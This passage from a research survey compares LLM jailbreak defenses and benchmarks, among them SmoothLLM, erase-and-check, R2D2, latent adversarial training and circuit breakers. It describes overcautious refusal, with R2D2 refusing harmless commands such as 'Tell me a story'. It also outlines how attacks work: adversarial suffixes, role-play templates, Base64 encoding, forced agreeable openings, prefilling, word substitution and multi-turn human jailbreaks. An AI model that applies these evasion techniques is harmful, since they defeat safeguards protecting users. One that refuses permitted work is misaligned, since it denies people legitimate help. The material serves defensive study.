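The certified accuracy is therefore just the filter's accuracy on requests with no attack. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92 percent of AdvBench's 520 behaviors. They also trained and tuned a small classifier, DistilBERT, on 400 of the behaviors, and it flagged all 120 held out for testing. AdvBench shaped this second filter directly, by supplying both its training data and its test data. The 100 percent figure may not hold for requests written in a different style.

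Kumar and colleagues extended the method to attacks that insert a block of text anywhere in the prompt, and to attacks that scatter single tokens through it. With scattered tokens, the number of versions to check grows quickly. Checking a prompt took a third of a second when allowing for two scattered tokens and 28 seconds when allowing for six. The researchers knew of no attack that scatters tokens this way, but included the case to prepare for future attacks.

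### What happened on other attack families

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, groups perplexity filters, token erasure and SmoothLLM under the heading "Against Adversarial Suffixes". In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues tested these defenses on other attacks as well as suffixes. They ran SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and 10 percent of the characters changed, and erase-and-check with a limit of 20 erased tokens, which is also the standard length of a GCG suffix.

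On Vicuna, the perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 80 percent to 3 percent, and SmoothLLM cut it to 4 percent. Both defenses were designed to stop suffix attacks like GCG. They gave little protection against PAIR and the role-play template, which use readable English and still worked more than half the time.

Erase-and-check had the opposite pattern, with attack success rates of 17 percent for GCG, 0 for PAIR and 1 for the template. Its certificate can't explain the low rates for PAIR and the template, because neither works by adding a short suffix. The more likely reason is that Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as its filter. Llama Guard is trained to recognize harmful content, and a harmful request remains harmful when someone wraps it in a story. Erasing tokens may also have helped, since it gives the filter up to 21 chances to flag each prompt. JailbreakBench has no results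 for Llama Guard alone, so the two effects are hard to separate. Most of the successful GCG attacks probably used requests that Llama Guard would have missed even without a suffix.

SmoothLLM also used Llama Guard, as its judge. But it needs a majority of the ten answers to be safe and isn't guaranteed to refuse when they aren't, whereas erase-and-check acts on a single flag. A harm classifier evidently isn't enough if the defense makes little use of its output.

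Chao and colleagues also tested two simpler defenses. One replaces each word with a synonym 5 percent of the time, and the other deletes words that are not in an English dictionary. The table shows success rates for PAIR and the attack that combines a template with random search.

| Defense | PAIR, Vicuna | PAIR, GPT-3.5 | PAIR, GPT-4 | Template plus search, Vicuna | Template plus search, Llama-2 | Template plus search, GPT-4 |
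|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 71% | 34% | 89% | 90% | 78% |
| Perplexity filter | 69% | 17% | 30% | 88% | 73% | 70% |
| SmoothLLM | 55% | 5% | 19% | 68% | 0% | 56% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 2% | 1% | 24% | 25% | 10% |
| Synonyms | 22% | 21% | 24% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Dictionary words only | 61% | 18% | 25% | 91% | 0% | 46% |

The combined attack, which uses both a readable role-play template and an unreadable suffix, seems to work differently on different models. Deleting non-dictionary words, which should ruin the suffix, stopped the attack completely on Llama-2 but had no effect on Vicuna. The template was probably enough on Vicuna, while the attack needed the suffix to work on Llama-2. Because the same prompt can act as a role-play attack on one model and a suffix attack on another, it is hard to say which type of attack a defense has stopped.

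Replacing about one word in twenty with a synonym cut the role-play template's success rate on Vicuna from 90 to 17 percent, while SmoothLLM's spelling changes left it at 73. So readable prompts can be fragile too, not just suffixes. Perhaps any fixed prompt depends on its wording more than it appears to. If so, an attacker could try a few different wordings, which JailbreakBench's test did not allow for.

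The GPT-3.5 results are suspicious because the perplexity filter is unlikely to have stopped three-quarters of PAIR's prompts on that model. The filter doesn't alter prompts, and it blocked few if any of PAIR's prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4. OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 between the two runs. The Vicuna results are more reliable because its weights stay the same.

Comparing scores across papers is harder still. Zou and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 56 percent of requests to Llama-2, with a new suffix for each, while Chao and colleagues reported 3 percent. Chao and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. But GCG reached only 6 percent even on the requests that JailbreakBench had taken from AdvBench, so most of this gap must come from the judge or some other difference in the setup.

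### The case for open prompts and a shared leaderboard

JailbreakBench was partly a response to this confusion. Chao and colleagues complained that researchers calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways, withheld their prompts, and relied on commercial models that changed without notice. Jailbreak Chat, the website that had collected the role-play template, had gone offline. JailbreakBench provided a public archive of prompts and responses so that others could check results, and a leaderboard, built on RobustBench's code, to show which methods were ahead.

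Chao and colleagues give three reasons for publishing working jailbreaks despite the risk: the code for most attacks was already public, a search engine could find most of the information the prompts are meant to elicit, and developers could train safer models on the prompts. They showed the material to leading AI companies before release. Within two months, other researchers were using parts of the benchmark, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5.

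Publishing attacks also makes the scores outdated, because developers can block the known prompts. The role-play template never worked on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in Chao and colleagues' tests, which they attribute to OpenAI probably having blocked the popular prompt. GCG's success on the GPT models fell to about 5 percent after its prompts were released, and they think patches are the likely reason here too. The 2026 MLCommons benchmark keeps its attacks private, partly to prevent such easy gains.

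To limit overfitting, Chao and colleagues also barred entrants from using the benchmark's own judge in an attack or defense, and they flag any defense that refuses more than 90 percent of the harmless requests. They also chose not to standardize the attacks, because they expected a good attacker to need a different attack for each defense.

Their own results did not meet that standard, as they acknowledge, because they replayed old prompts, which they call possibly the simplest type of evaluation. A replayed score is only a lower bound on the worst case, so high scores are more informative than low ones. The template's 90 percent against the perplexity filter is solid evidence that the filter fails, because the prompts were not adapted to it. GCG's 3 percent, and erase-and-check's low scores on PAIR and the template, show only that the old prompts stopped working.

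### Suffix filters after 2023

SmoothLLM's four designers soon looked beyond suffixes. All four contributed to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (February 2024), which replaces SmoothLLM's random character changes with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning. The new defense is meant to stop various types of jailbreak, and the paper tests it against three. New attacks such as PAIR, which the same four had helped to create, are a plausible cause of the change. JailbreakBench's leaderboard can't have prompted it, because the benchmark appeared two months after the paper.

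Vicuna, Llama-2 and their scores are long out of date, but researchers still use the filters as baselines, or standard defenses, for testing new attacks. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests its attack on a perplexity filter and on SmoothLLM with six copies. It sets the filter's threshold much as Jain and colleagues did, at the highest perplexity among its plain harmful requests. *ArtPrompt* (2024), which hides words in pictures made of text characters, used AdvBench's requests for this and got a threshold of 175.57. An attack in fluent English can beat such a baseline without being especially strong.

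Other researchers have since applied the perplexity filter in new settings. *MemPoison* (2026) calls it a common defense and tests it on the notes that an AI agent saves in its long-term memory, where an attacker may try to plant false ones. A strict threshold suppressed some older attacks, but it worked less well on MemPoison's natural-looking notes unless the agent also lost useful memories. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter can require almost no extra computation, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities, but it may wrongly flag code, web addresses and mathematics.

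New defenses built only for suffixes also continue to appear. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) splits a prompt into segments and uses a trained classifier to find and remove any that belong to a suffix. The training and test suffixes come from the same collection, so a good score on the test suffixes shows that the classifier recognizes new examples of the kinds it trained on. Two more tests, one using AdvBench, check how well it generalizes and how often it removes harmless text.

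Attackers have adjusted to the filters. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), perplexity filters are so well established that low perplexity has become a de facto requirement for new attacks. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes suffixes that take little compute to find and are about as probable as ordinary instructions. It finds that filters tuned to GCG's gibberish, the feature that made suffix attacks easiest to detect in 2023, are not enough to stop them. Measuring the suffix's perplexity separately from the rest of the prompt might help filters catch some of these attacks.

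## 2024: HarmBench and models trained against its attacks

Most defenses in 2023 filtered or altered prompts and left the model unchanged. In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench and a defense that retrains the model. They trained the model against one attack, GCG, then tested it against all the text attacks in the benchmark. The results are unusually direct evidence of whether a defense works against attacks outside the family it was trained on.

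### What HarmBench standardized

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of which involve an image. Its first comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Mazeika and colleagues wanted a common suite because earlier papers had used at least nine different setups and seldom compared the same attacks, so nobody could tell which attack was strongest. Under older scoring methods, the length of the model's answer could change an attack's success rate by up to 30 percent. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens.

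Mazeika and colleagues also argued that a common suite would let attacks and defenses develop together, with developers hardening models against the strongest attacks and attackers looking for ways past those defenses. They expected both sides to optimize for the same score, which could distort it. They therefore set aside 410 behaviors for final tests and left 100 for tuning. They also supplied a second judge for development, so that nobody would optimize against the judge that decides the final score.

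HarmBench has no such split for attacks, so a developer can train a model on any of its attacks and then report the model's score on the same attack.

Seven of HarmBench's sixteen text attacks are suffix attacks, made up of three versions of GCG and four other token searches. Another is the plain request with no attack added. The rest include PAIR, a similar rewriting attack called TAP that explores several rewordings at once, a set of persuasion techniques, and role-play templates that people had posted online. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked on all the models. Robustness varied a lot between model families but didn't depend on size within a family, which suggested to Mazeika and colleagues that training matters more than scale.

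### R2D2: training on a moving set of suffixes

Jain and colleagues tried adversarial training in 2023 with a fixed set of harmful prompts, but it did not work. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), developed by Mazeika and colleagues, keeps updating the attacks as the model changes. Madry and colleagues had done something similar for images with PGD, but R2D2 uses GCG, which is much slower. Finding one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 minutes on an A100, a processor widely used for training.

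R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each step it draws eight prompts from the pool and runs GCG on each for five steps against the current model. It then adjusts the model to resist the updated prompts and returns them to the pool. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training lasted 500 steps, so each place in the pool was drawn about 22 times on average.

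For an attack prompt x and the agreeable opening t that GCG aims for, R2D2 uses two losses to push the model the other way:

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(refusal | x)

The away loss rises with the probability that the model will produce the opening, from 0.1 at 10 percent to 2.3 at 90 percent. The toward loss falls as a fixed refusal becomes more likely. A third loss, from training on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful, and R2D2 minimizes the sum of all three. The run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Writing eight new suffixes from scratch at every step would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours.

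Mazeika and colleagues say they chose to train against GCG because it was the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. This could be evidence that a benchmark shaped a defense, since they based the choice on comparisons of attacks. But two of GCG's four inventors also worked on HarmBench, so the team might well have started with GCG anyway.

### Results inside and outside the trained family

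R2D2 starts from the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, and uses the training code for the chatbot Zephyr 7B, so Zephyr is the natural comparison. The table gives attack success rates over all the text behaviors, with Llama 2 7B Chat as a second comparison.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 62.5% | 4.9% | 21.2% |
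| GCG, one suffix found on four models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| TAP, prompts found on GPT-4 | 69.3% | 54.3% | 7.8% |
| Persuasion | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |

GCG almost never succeeded against R2D2, and the other four token searches succeeded at most 5.5 percent of the time. R2D2 made little difference to how often PAIR and TAP succeeded. The gap was wider on the 200 short requests that resemble AdvBench's, where GCG never succeeded and TAP succeeded 76.5 percent of the time.

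R2D2 fails against TAP even when the attacker doesn't adapt to it. In the version labeled "prompts found on GPT-4", Mazeika and colleagues replayed prompts that TAP had optimized against that model, and more than half still worked on R2D2. So the change of attack family is enough to explain the failure.

The training also gave some protection against other attacks. The success rate of AutoDAN, which starts from hand-written jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, fell from 75 to 17 percent, and that of human-written templates fell from 66 to 13.6 percent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can give broad robustness, but that it helped less against attacks unlike GCG. They suggested that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

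Llama 2 has almost the opposite profile. Its developers trained it through several rounds of human red-teaming, and it resisted readable attacks very well but was weaker than R2D2 against GCG. These results are consistent with each model being strongest against the kind of attack its developers used, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How the weights decide which model looks safer

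Whether R2D2 or Llama 2 ranks as safer depends on how much of the score comes from suffix attacks. The three GCG rows average a 3.5 percent attack success rate on R2D2 and 24.5 percent on Llama 2. PAIR and the two TAP rows average 54.4 percent on R2D2 and 8.8 percent on Llama 2.

Let w be the weight of the GCG attacks, with the rest of the weight on the rewriting attacks. The two models tie when

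3.5w + 54.4(1 − w) = 24.5w + 8.8(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.68. R2D2 ranks as safer if GCG makes up more than about 68 percent of the suite. With equal weights, its average is 28.9 percent and Llama 2's is 16.6. On GCG alone, R2D2 was the most robust of the models that Mazeika and colleagues compared, and this is the result they emphasize.

Adding more suffix attacks doesn't necessarily help R2D2. Replacing the three GCG rows with all seven token searches raises the threshold to about 80 percent. Llama 2 already resisted most of the weaker searches, so including them narrows R2D2's lead.

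Averaged equally over all sixteen attacks, R2D2 scores 18.9 percent and Llama 2 scores 8.4. Excluding the seven token searches raises R2D2's average to 31.4 percent and lowers Llama 2's to 4.2. HarmBench's emphasis on suffixes therefore made R2D2 look considerably safer than it would on the other attacks, but still less safe than Llama 2.

### How much came from GCG and how much from refusal training

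Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers. R2D2's training taught it to refuse as well as to resist suffixes. On the 200 short requests with no attack, Zephyr complied 83 percent of the time and R2D2 complied 1 percent. Some of R2D2's apparent transfer could come from simply learning to refuse.

A comparison in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the two effects. The researchers trained the same models either to refuse plain harmful requests or with R2D2, and attacked them with HarmBench's code. They averaged the attack success rates over three judges.

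| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| with refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
| with R2D2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| with refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% |
| with R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

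On Mistral, refusal training alone cut the success rate of human templates from 72.9 to 15.3 percent, and R2D2 cut it slightly less. The drop that Mazeika and colleagues reported for human templates is therefore probably an effect of learning to refuse. The drop in AutoDAN's success rate looks more like real transfer from training against GCG, since R2D2 defended against AutoDAN much better than refusal training did. PAIR's success rate hardly changed.

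Llama 3 does not fit this pattern. R2D2 reduced PAIR's success by a third compared with refusal training, but GCG's by only a fifth. Training on suffixes can evidently coincide with better resistance to rewriting, at least in a model that already had substantial safety training. Part of the gain may be extra caution. On a test of harmless requests that sound risky, Llama 3 answered 96.4 percent after refusal training but 90.2 percent after R2D2.

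### Overfitting to the wording of requests

A model can overfit to a benchmark's requests as well as to its attacks. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) noticed that HarmBench and AdvBench mostly phrase their requests as commands, such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". R2D2 had learned to refuse that phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some dangerous requests when the user phrased them politely.

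Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same habit in models they had trained on HarmBench's data, though these refused far fewer harmless commands than R2D2 did. Standard tests of usefulness had not detected the problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user. R2D2 had seemed capable in tests without the template and safe in tests with it, but users always get the model with the template.

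This may also help explain R2D2's weakness against PAIR and TAP. Both attacks reword the request, and that alone could get them past a model that had partly learned to refuse commands. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. If it is right, some of R2D2's apparent failures against an unfamiliar attack family are failures to recognize the same request in different words.

### Attacking the activations instead of the prompt

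In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) observed that adversarial training struggles with failures unlike the attacks it uses. They proposed disturbing the model's activations during training, without searching for prompts that cause the failure. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and they represent what the model has computed so far. The paper appeared a month after HarmBench, so R2D2's results probably did not prompt it.

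Activations are continuous, unlike tokens, so latent adversarial training can search for harmful changes within a limit ε, as adversarial training does for images.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. Suppose f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns those into an answer. Each harmful request comes with a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker first looks for the change δ that makes the harmful answer most likely:

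δ* = argmin over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The training then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses despite the change:

min over θ of Σ ℓ(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers and added loss terms that push the attacker and the model away from the answers each should avoid. They also trained on harmless conversations to limit side effects. In Casper and colleagues' untargeted version, the attacker only tries to make the correct answer less likely, without aiming for a particular harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the untargeted version defended much worse against GCG and against prefilling, an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer.

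Sheshadri and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model by combining latent training with similar changes to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. PAIR succeeded on this model 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent after refusal training alone. GCG's success rate fell from 3.9 to 0.9 percent, and prefilling's fell from 13.5 to 6.8 percent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.9 to 61.3 percent. On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used over 700 times fewer passes through the model. The researchers could still find working jailbreaks by hand.

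These success rates come from a strict judge. When HarmBench's judge scored the same attacks on the original Llama 3, PAIR's success rate was 54 percent instead of 8.9, and GCG's was 59.6 instead of 19.7. The defenses ranked much the same under both judges, but switching judges changed PAIR's rate on the original model by more than any defense did.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained models against changes to the input embeddings only. A full training run took about 300 times less computation than R2D2's. PAIR succeeded on 40 percent of requests to R2D2 and 10 percent of requests to their version of Zephyr, although they tested only 40 behaviors. PAIR still worked often on their versions of Mistral and Phi-3, so training against embedding changes doesn't reliably protect a model from attacks that rewrite the request.

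### Why different attacks might share a weakness

Changes to activations can stand in for unfamiliar attacks only if different attacks affect the model in similar ways. To look for such a similarity, Yu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages. They call this difference the refusal feature. It is a direction in the space of activations that tracks the model's representation of how harmful a request is.

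Yu and colleagues then measured how GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human templates shifted the activations of harmful requests. All four shifted them toward the harmless side, roughly along this direction. When they reset the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is stronger evidence than the similarity alone because it shows that the attacks depend on the shift.

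Their defense, ReFAT, removes the refusal feature during some of the training on harmful requests, so the model has to learn other ways of recognizing harm. ReFAT doesn't have to search for a perturbation. On Mistral, it reduced GCG's success rate to 16.6 percent and PAIR's to 21.8 percent, both lower than with R2D2. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded less often against Sheshadri and colleagues' model than against ReFAT (9.1 percent compared with 13.3), but PAIR succeeded more often (20.7 percent compared with 11.5).

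ReFAT's failures show that a defense can avoid relying on a list of attacks and still have coverage problems, because it depends on the examples its designers used to define harm. Some GCG suffixes still worked when they made the model answer in Italian or in heavy slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal feature from instructions in a very different style, and they suggest using more varied language.

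### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case against training on attacks. Zou had led the work on GCG and contributed to HarmBench, and the paper cites R2D2's limited generalization as a reason to try something else. It argues that there are endless ways to ask for a harmful answer, but the model has to represent the harmful content internally to write it. A defense that disrupts this representation shouldn't depend on which attack produced it.

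The method, representation rerouting, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. It uses two sets of examples. One contains harmful requests and answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations. For a text x, let r_old be the activations of the frozen copy and r_new those of the model in training. The losses are

L_reroute = max(0, cos(r_old(x), r_new(x))) for harmful text

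L_retain = ‖r_old(x) − r_new(x)‖₂ for ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimizing the first loss turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, while minimizing the second keeps the activations for ordinary text unchanged. Training begins with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on both losses. Training took 20 minutes on one A100.

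After this training, a model under attack may start giving a harmful answer and then lapse into nonsense. Models that already refuse well need a further step, because a harmful request normally triggers a refusal before any harmful content appears. For these models, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some training examples, leaving only the harmful answers.

They added circuit breakers to the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B and compared the result with R2D2 on the strongest attacks in HarmBench and several other attacks. The first column below shows the Mistral model before this change.

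| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, prompts found on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Human-written templates | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Optimized input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |

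R2D2 was still slightly better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, and against translation, but circuit breakers did much better on everything else. In a suite of only GCG and PAIR, R2D2 would do better overall only if GCG had more than about 91 percent of the weight. Circuit breakers also caused fewer unnecessary refusals. On 500 ordinary requests from real users, the original Mistral refused 2 percent, the model with circuit breakers 3.4 percent and R2D2 10.6 percent. On Llama 3, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of attacks over ten tests from 38.1 to 3.8 percent.

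HarmBench probably helped steer defenders toward more general methods. R2D2 would have looked nearly perfect if the benchmark had included only suffix attacks, and its weakness against PAIR and TAP would have gone unnoticed. Casper and colleagues' earlier paper suggests that the field was moving toward general methods anyway, but HarmBench revealed a specific failure for the next defense to fix.

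Zou and colleagues describe the attacks as unseen. The attacks were not in the training data, but the researchers chose the method's settings using stored attacks on HarmBench's validation behaviors. The benchmark's rules allow this, since the test behaviors were different. However, the paper does not report excluding the attack methods used for tuning from the final test, so some of those scores may not measure performance against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

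Circuit breakers also depend on which harms their designers include in training. Zou and colleagues trained a separate version of Llama 3 on each of six categories of harm and found that each version worked best on categories close to its own. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore have less need for a complete list of attacks, but their choice of harms matters more.

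Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and human attackers later exploited longer ones. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, also undercut the white-box results by raising the embedding attack's success rate to 100 percent with a few simple changes. That attack requires the model's weights and doesn't correspond to any text a user could type, so its success does not prove that ordinary jailbreaks would work equally well. But it does cast doubt on Mazeika and colleagues' view that an existing set of attacks is a good enough test for defenses built into a model. Nasr and colleagues tested that view harder in 2025 by including circuit breakers among the defenses they attacked adaptively.

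## 2024 to 2026: encodings, role-play and conversations of several turns

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers mostly withstood HarmBench's attacks, but HarmBench includes little role-play, contains no ciphers and puts every request in a single message. JailbreakBench has no ciphers or conversations of several turns either. In 2024, researchers began testing the new defenses on the kinds of attack these benchmarks had left out.

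### Why encodings and role-play work

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For example, an attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then very unlikely to come next. This worked on 22 percent of harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6 percent when the required opening was a plain "Hello!" GCG searches for suffixes that produce the same kind of opening. Role-play templates produce it with detailed instructions about a character, who often has a fixed opening line.

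The other reason is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does. Large models learn to read Base64 from the web, but their safety training probably includes no harmful requests in Base64. The model can then decode such a request and answer it instead of refusing. The same can happen with ciphers, rare languages and unusual output formats.

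Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. They labeled the answers by hand and counted an attack as successful when the model gave an on-topic answer to the harmful request.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play template | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" template | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
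| Best of 28 attacks for each request | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Role-play worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, but Base64 worked more often. GPT-3.5 usually could not decode Base64 requests, and 91 percent of its answers to them were too confused to classify. A more capable model can therefore be vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor could not understand. But a small classifier used as a guardrail cannot flag a Base64 request if it cannot read Base64. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

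Claude v1.3 looks like an early case of a defense tailored to one family of attacks. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed. The model even refused a harmless request in the same templates, but it remained vulnerable to Base64 and several other attacks. HarmBench and JailbreakBench did not exist yet, so neither can have prompted this defense. Role-play jailbreaks were spreading on social media at the time, which was enough reason for a developer to train against them.

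The strongest attacks in the study combined techniques. Base64 plus two techniques based on competing objectives worked on 56 percent of requests to GPT-4, and a longer combination worked on 94 percent. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also combines attacks that a model resists individually. Testing each family of attacks separately would miss this weakness.

Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of these closed models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this explanation a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

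### Missing ciphers and the label "obfuscation"

Ease of automation, the rival explanation for what benchmarks contain, does not explain why HarmBench has no ciphers, because encoding a request in Base64 takes one line of code and no search. The choice of models may explain it better. Many of the models Mazeika and colleagues tested were open, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and may have been no better than GPT-3.5 at reading Base64. An attack that most of the tested models could not understand would have looked weak in 2024, even if it worked on the largest ones.

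A broad category name can hide the gap. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines obfuscation as burying harmful content in harmless symbols, questions, synonyms or data. Wei and colleagues use the word for ciphers, altered spellings and translation. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* classifies search methods such as GCG by how the resulting prompt works, so an auditor has to assign GCG's suffixes to some mechanism. The auditor could reasonably choose obfuscation, since the suffixes surround a request with meaningless symbols. HarmBench would then count as covering obfuscation solely because of its suffix searches.

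Defenses can treat suffixes and ciphers very differently. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers short suffixes but not ciphers. A developer who saw a tick next to "obfuscation" would not know which of these a benchmark had tested. Even "cipher" may be too broad a category. On GPT-4, Base64 worked 34 percent of the time, while replacing letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols worked 9 percent of the time. ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places, worked 16 percent of the time, but in 62 percent of cases GPT-4's replies were too confused to classify.

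### Human red-teamers against four defenses

In August 2024, Li and colleagues reported what happened when experienced people attacked the new defenses in ordinary conversations. Most of these red-teamers had already tested at least three leading models before release. They attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B:

- circuit breakers
- Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training
- DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer
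- Cygnet, a closed model from the company Gray Swan AI that also uses circuit breaking

Li and colleagues excluded defenses optimized against a particular attack, to prevent overfitting, and cited the HarmBench paper as an example. The four defenses they tested were the most plausible candidates for stopping unfamiliar attacks, so their failures are more informative than another failure by R2D2 would have been. The study also excluded guardrails, so it tests only the defended models and not a complete product.

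Red-teamers targeted 240 of HarmBench's test behaviors. Each had 30 minutes per behavior and used a chat interface, with no access to the model's weights or probabilities. If the first person got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and a third person could try if the reviewer rejected it, for a total of up to 90 minutes per behavior. A success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the answer as harmful.

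For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks with HarmBench's default settings: GCG, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN, PAIR, GPTFuzzer (which mutates human-written templates) and prompts written by a language model without feedback. The combined column counts a behavior if any of the six attacks succeeded on it.

| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Six automated attacks combined | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
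| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

On the three open defenses, human attackers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of the combined automated attacks. The gap for Cygnet is less certain because its automated figures come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt. Even so, automated attacks had a reported success rate of zero against Cygnet, while human attackers got harmful answers to most of their requests.

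The automated scores were also a poor guide to which defense would hold up best against people. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training had almost equal automated scores, but people's success rate was 24 percentage points higher against latent adversarial training. Cygnet had the best automated scores but did worse than circuit breakers against people. Some of these differences may come from the attackers, since the team changed over time and its members varied in skill.

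In a survey afterward, the red-teamers described different weaknesses in each defense. Several said that circuit breakers reacted to particular words, so replacing those words with invented ones often got around the defense. One found that a trick based on reversing meanings worked well on Cygnet but almost never on the model with latent adversarial training. These are the impressions of a few people, but they suggest that a defense designed without a particular attack in mind can still have gaps of its own, some of which depend on wording.

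Li and colleagues published the successful attempts as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, a dataset of 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations. It records the attacker's main tactic, notes and time taken, but leaves out the model's answers and some sensitive conversations. The dataset also includes attacks on a model that had undergone unlearning, a procedure meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. On that model, the share of questions for which people recovered answers was 25.6 percentage points higher than for the six automated attacks combined.

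### Human skill and the number of turns

The study compared human attackers who could hold a conversation with automated attacks that could not, so it changed two things at once. The people could also change the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and their limit was time instead of computation. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. About 92 percent of the successful human attacks on HarmBench took more than one turn, but this does not show that people would have failed with only one. A cleaner design would test people and programs separately, each with one turn and with several.

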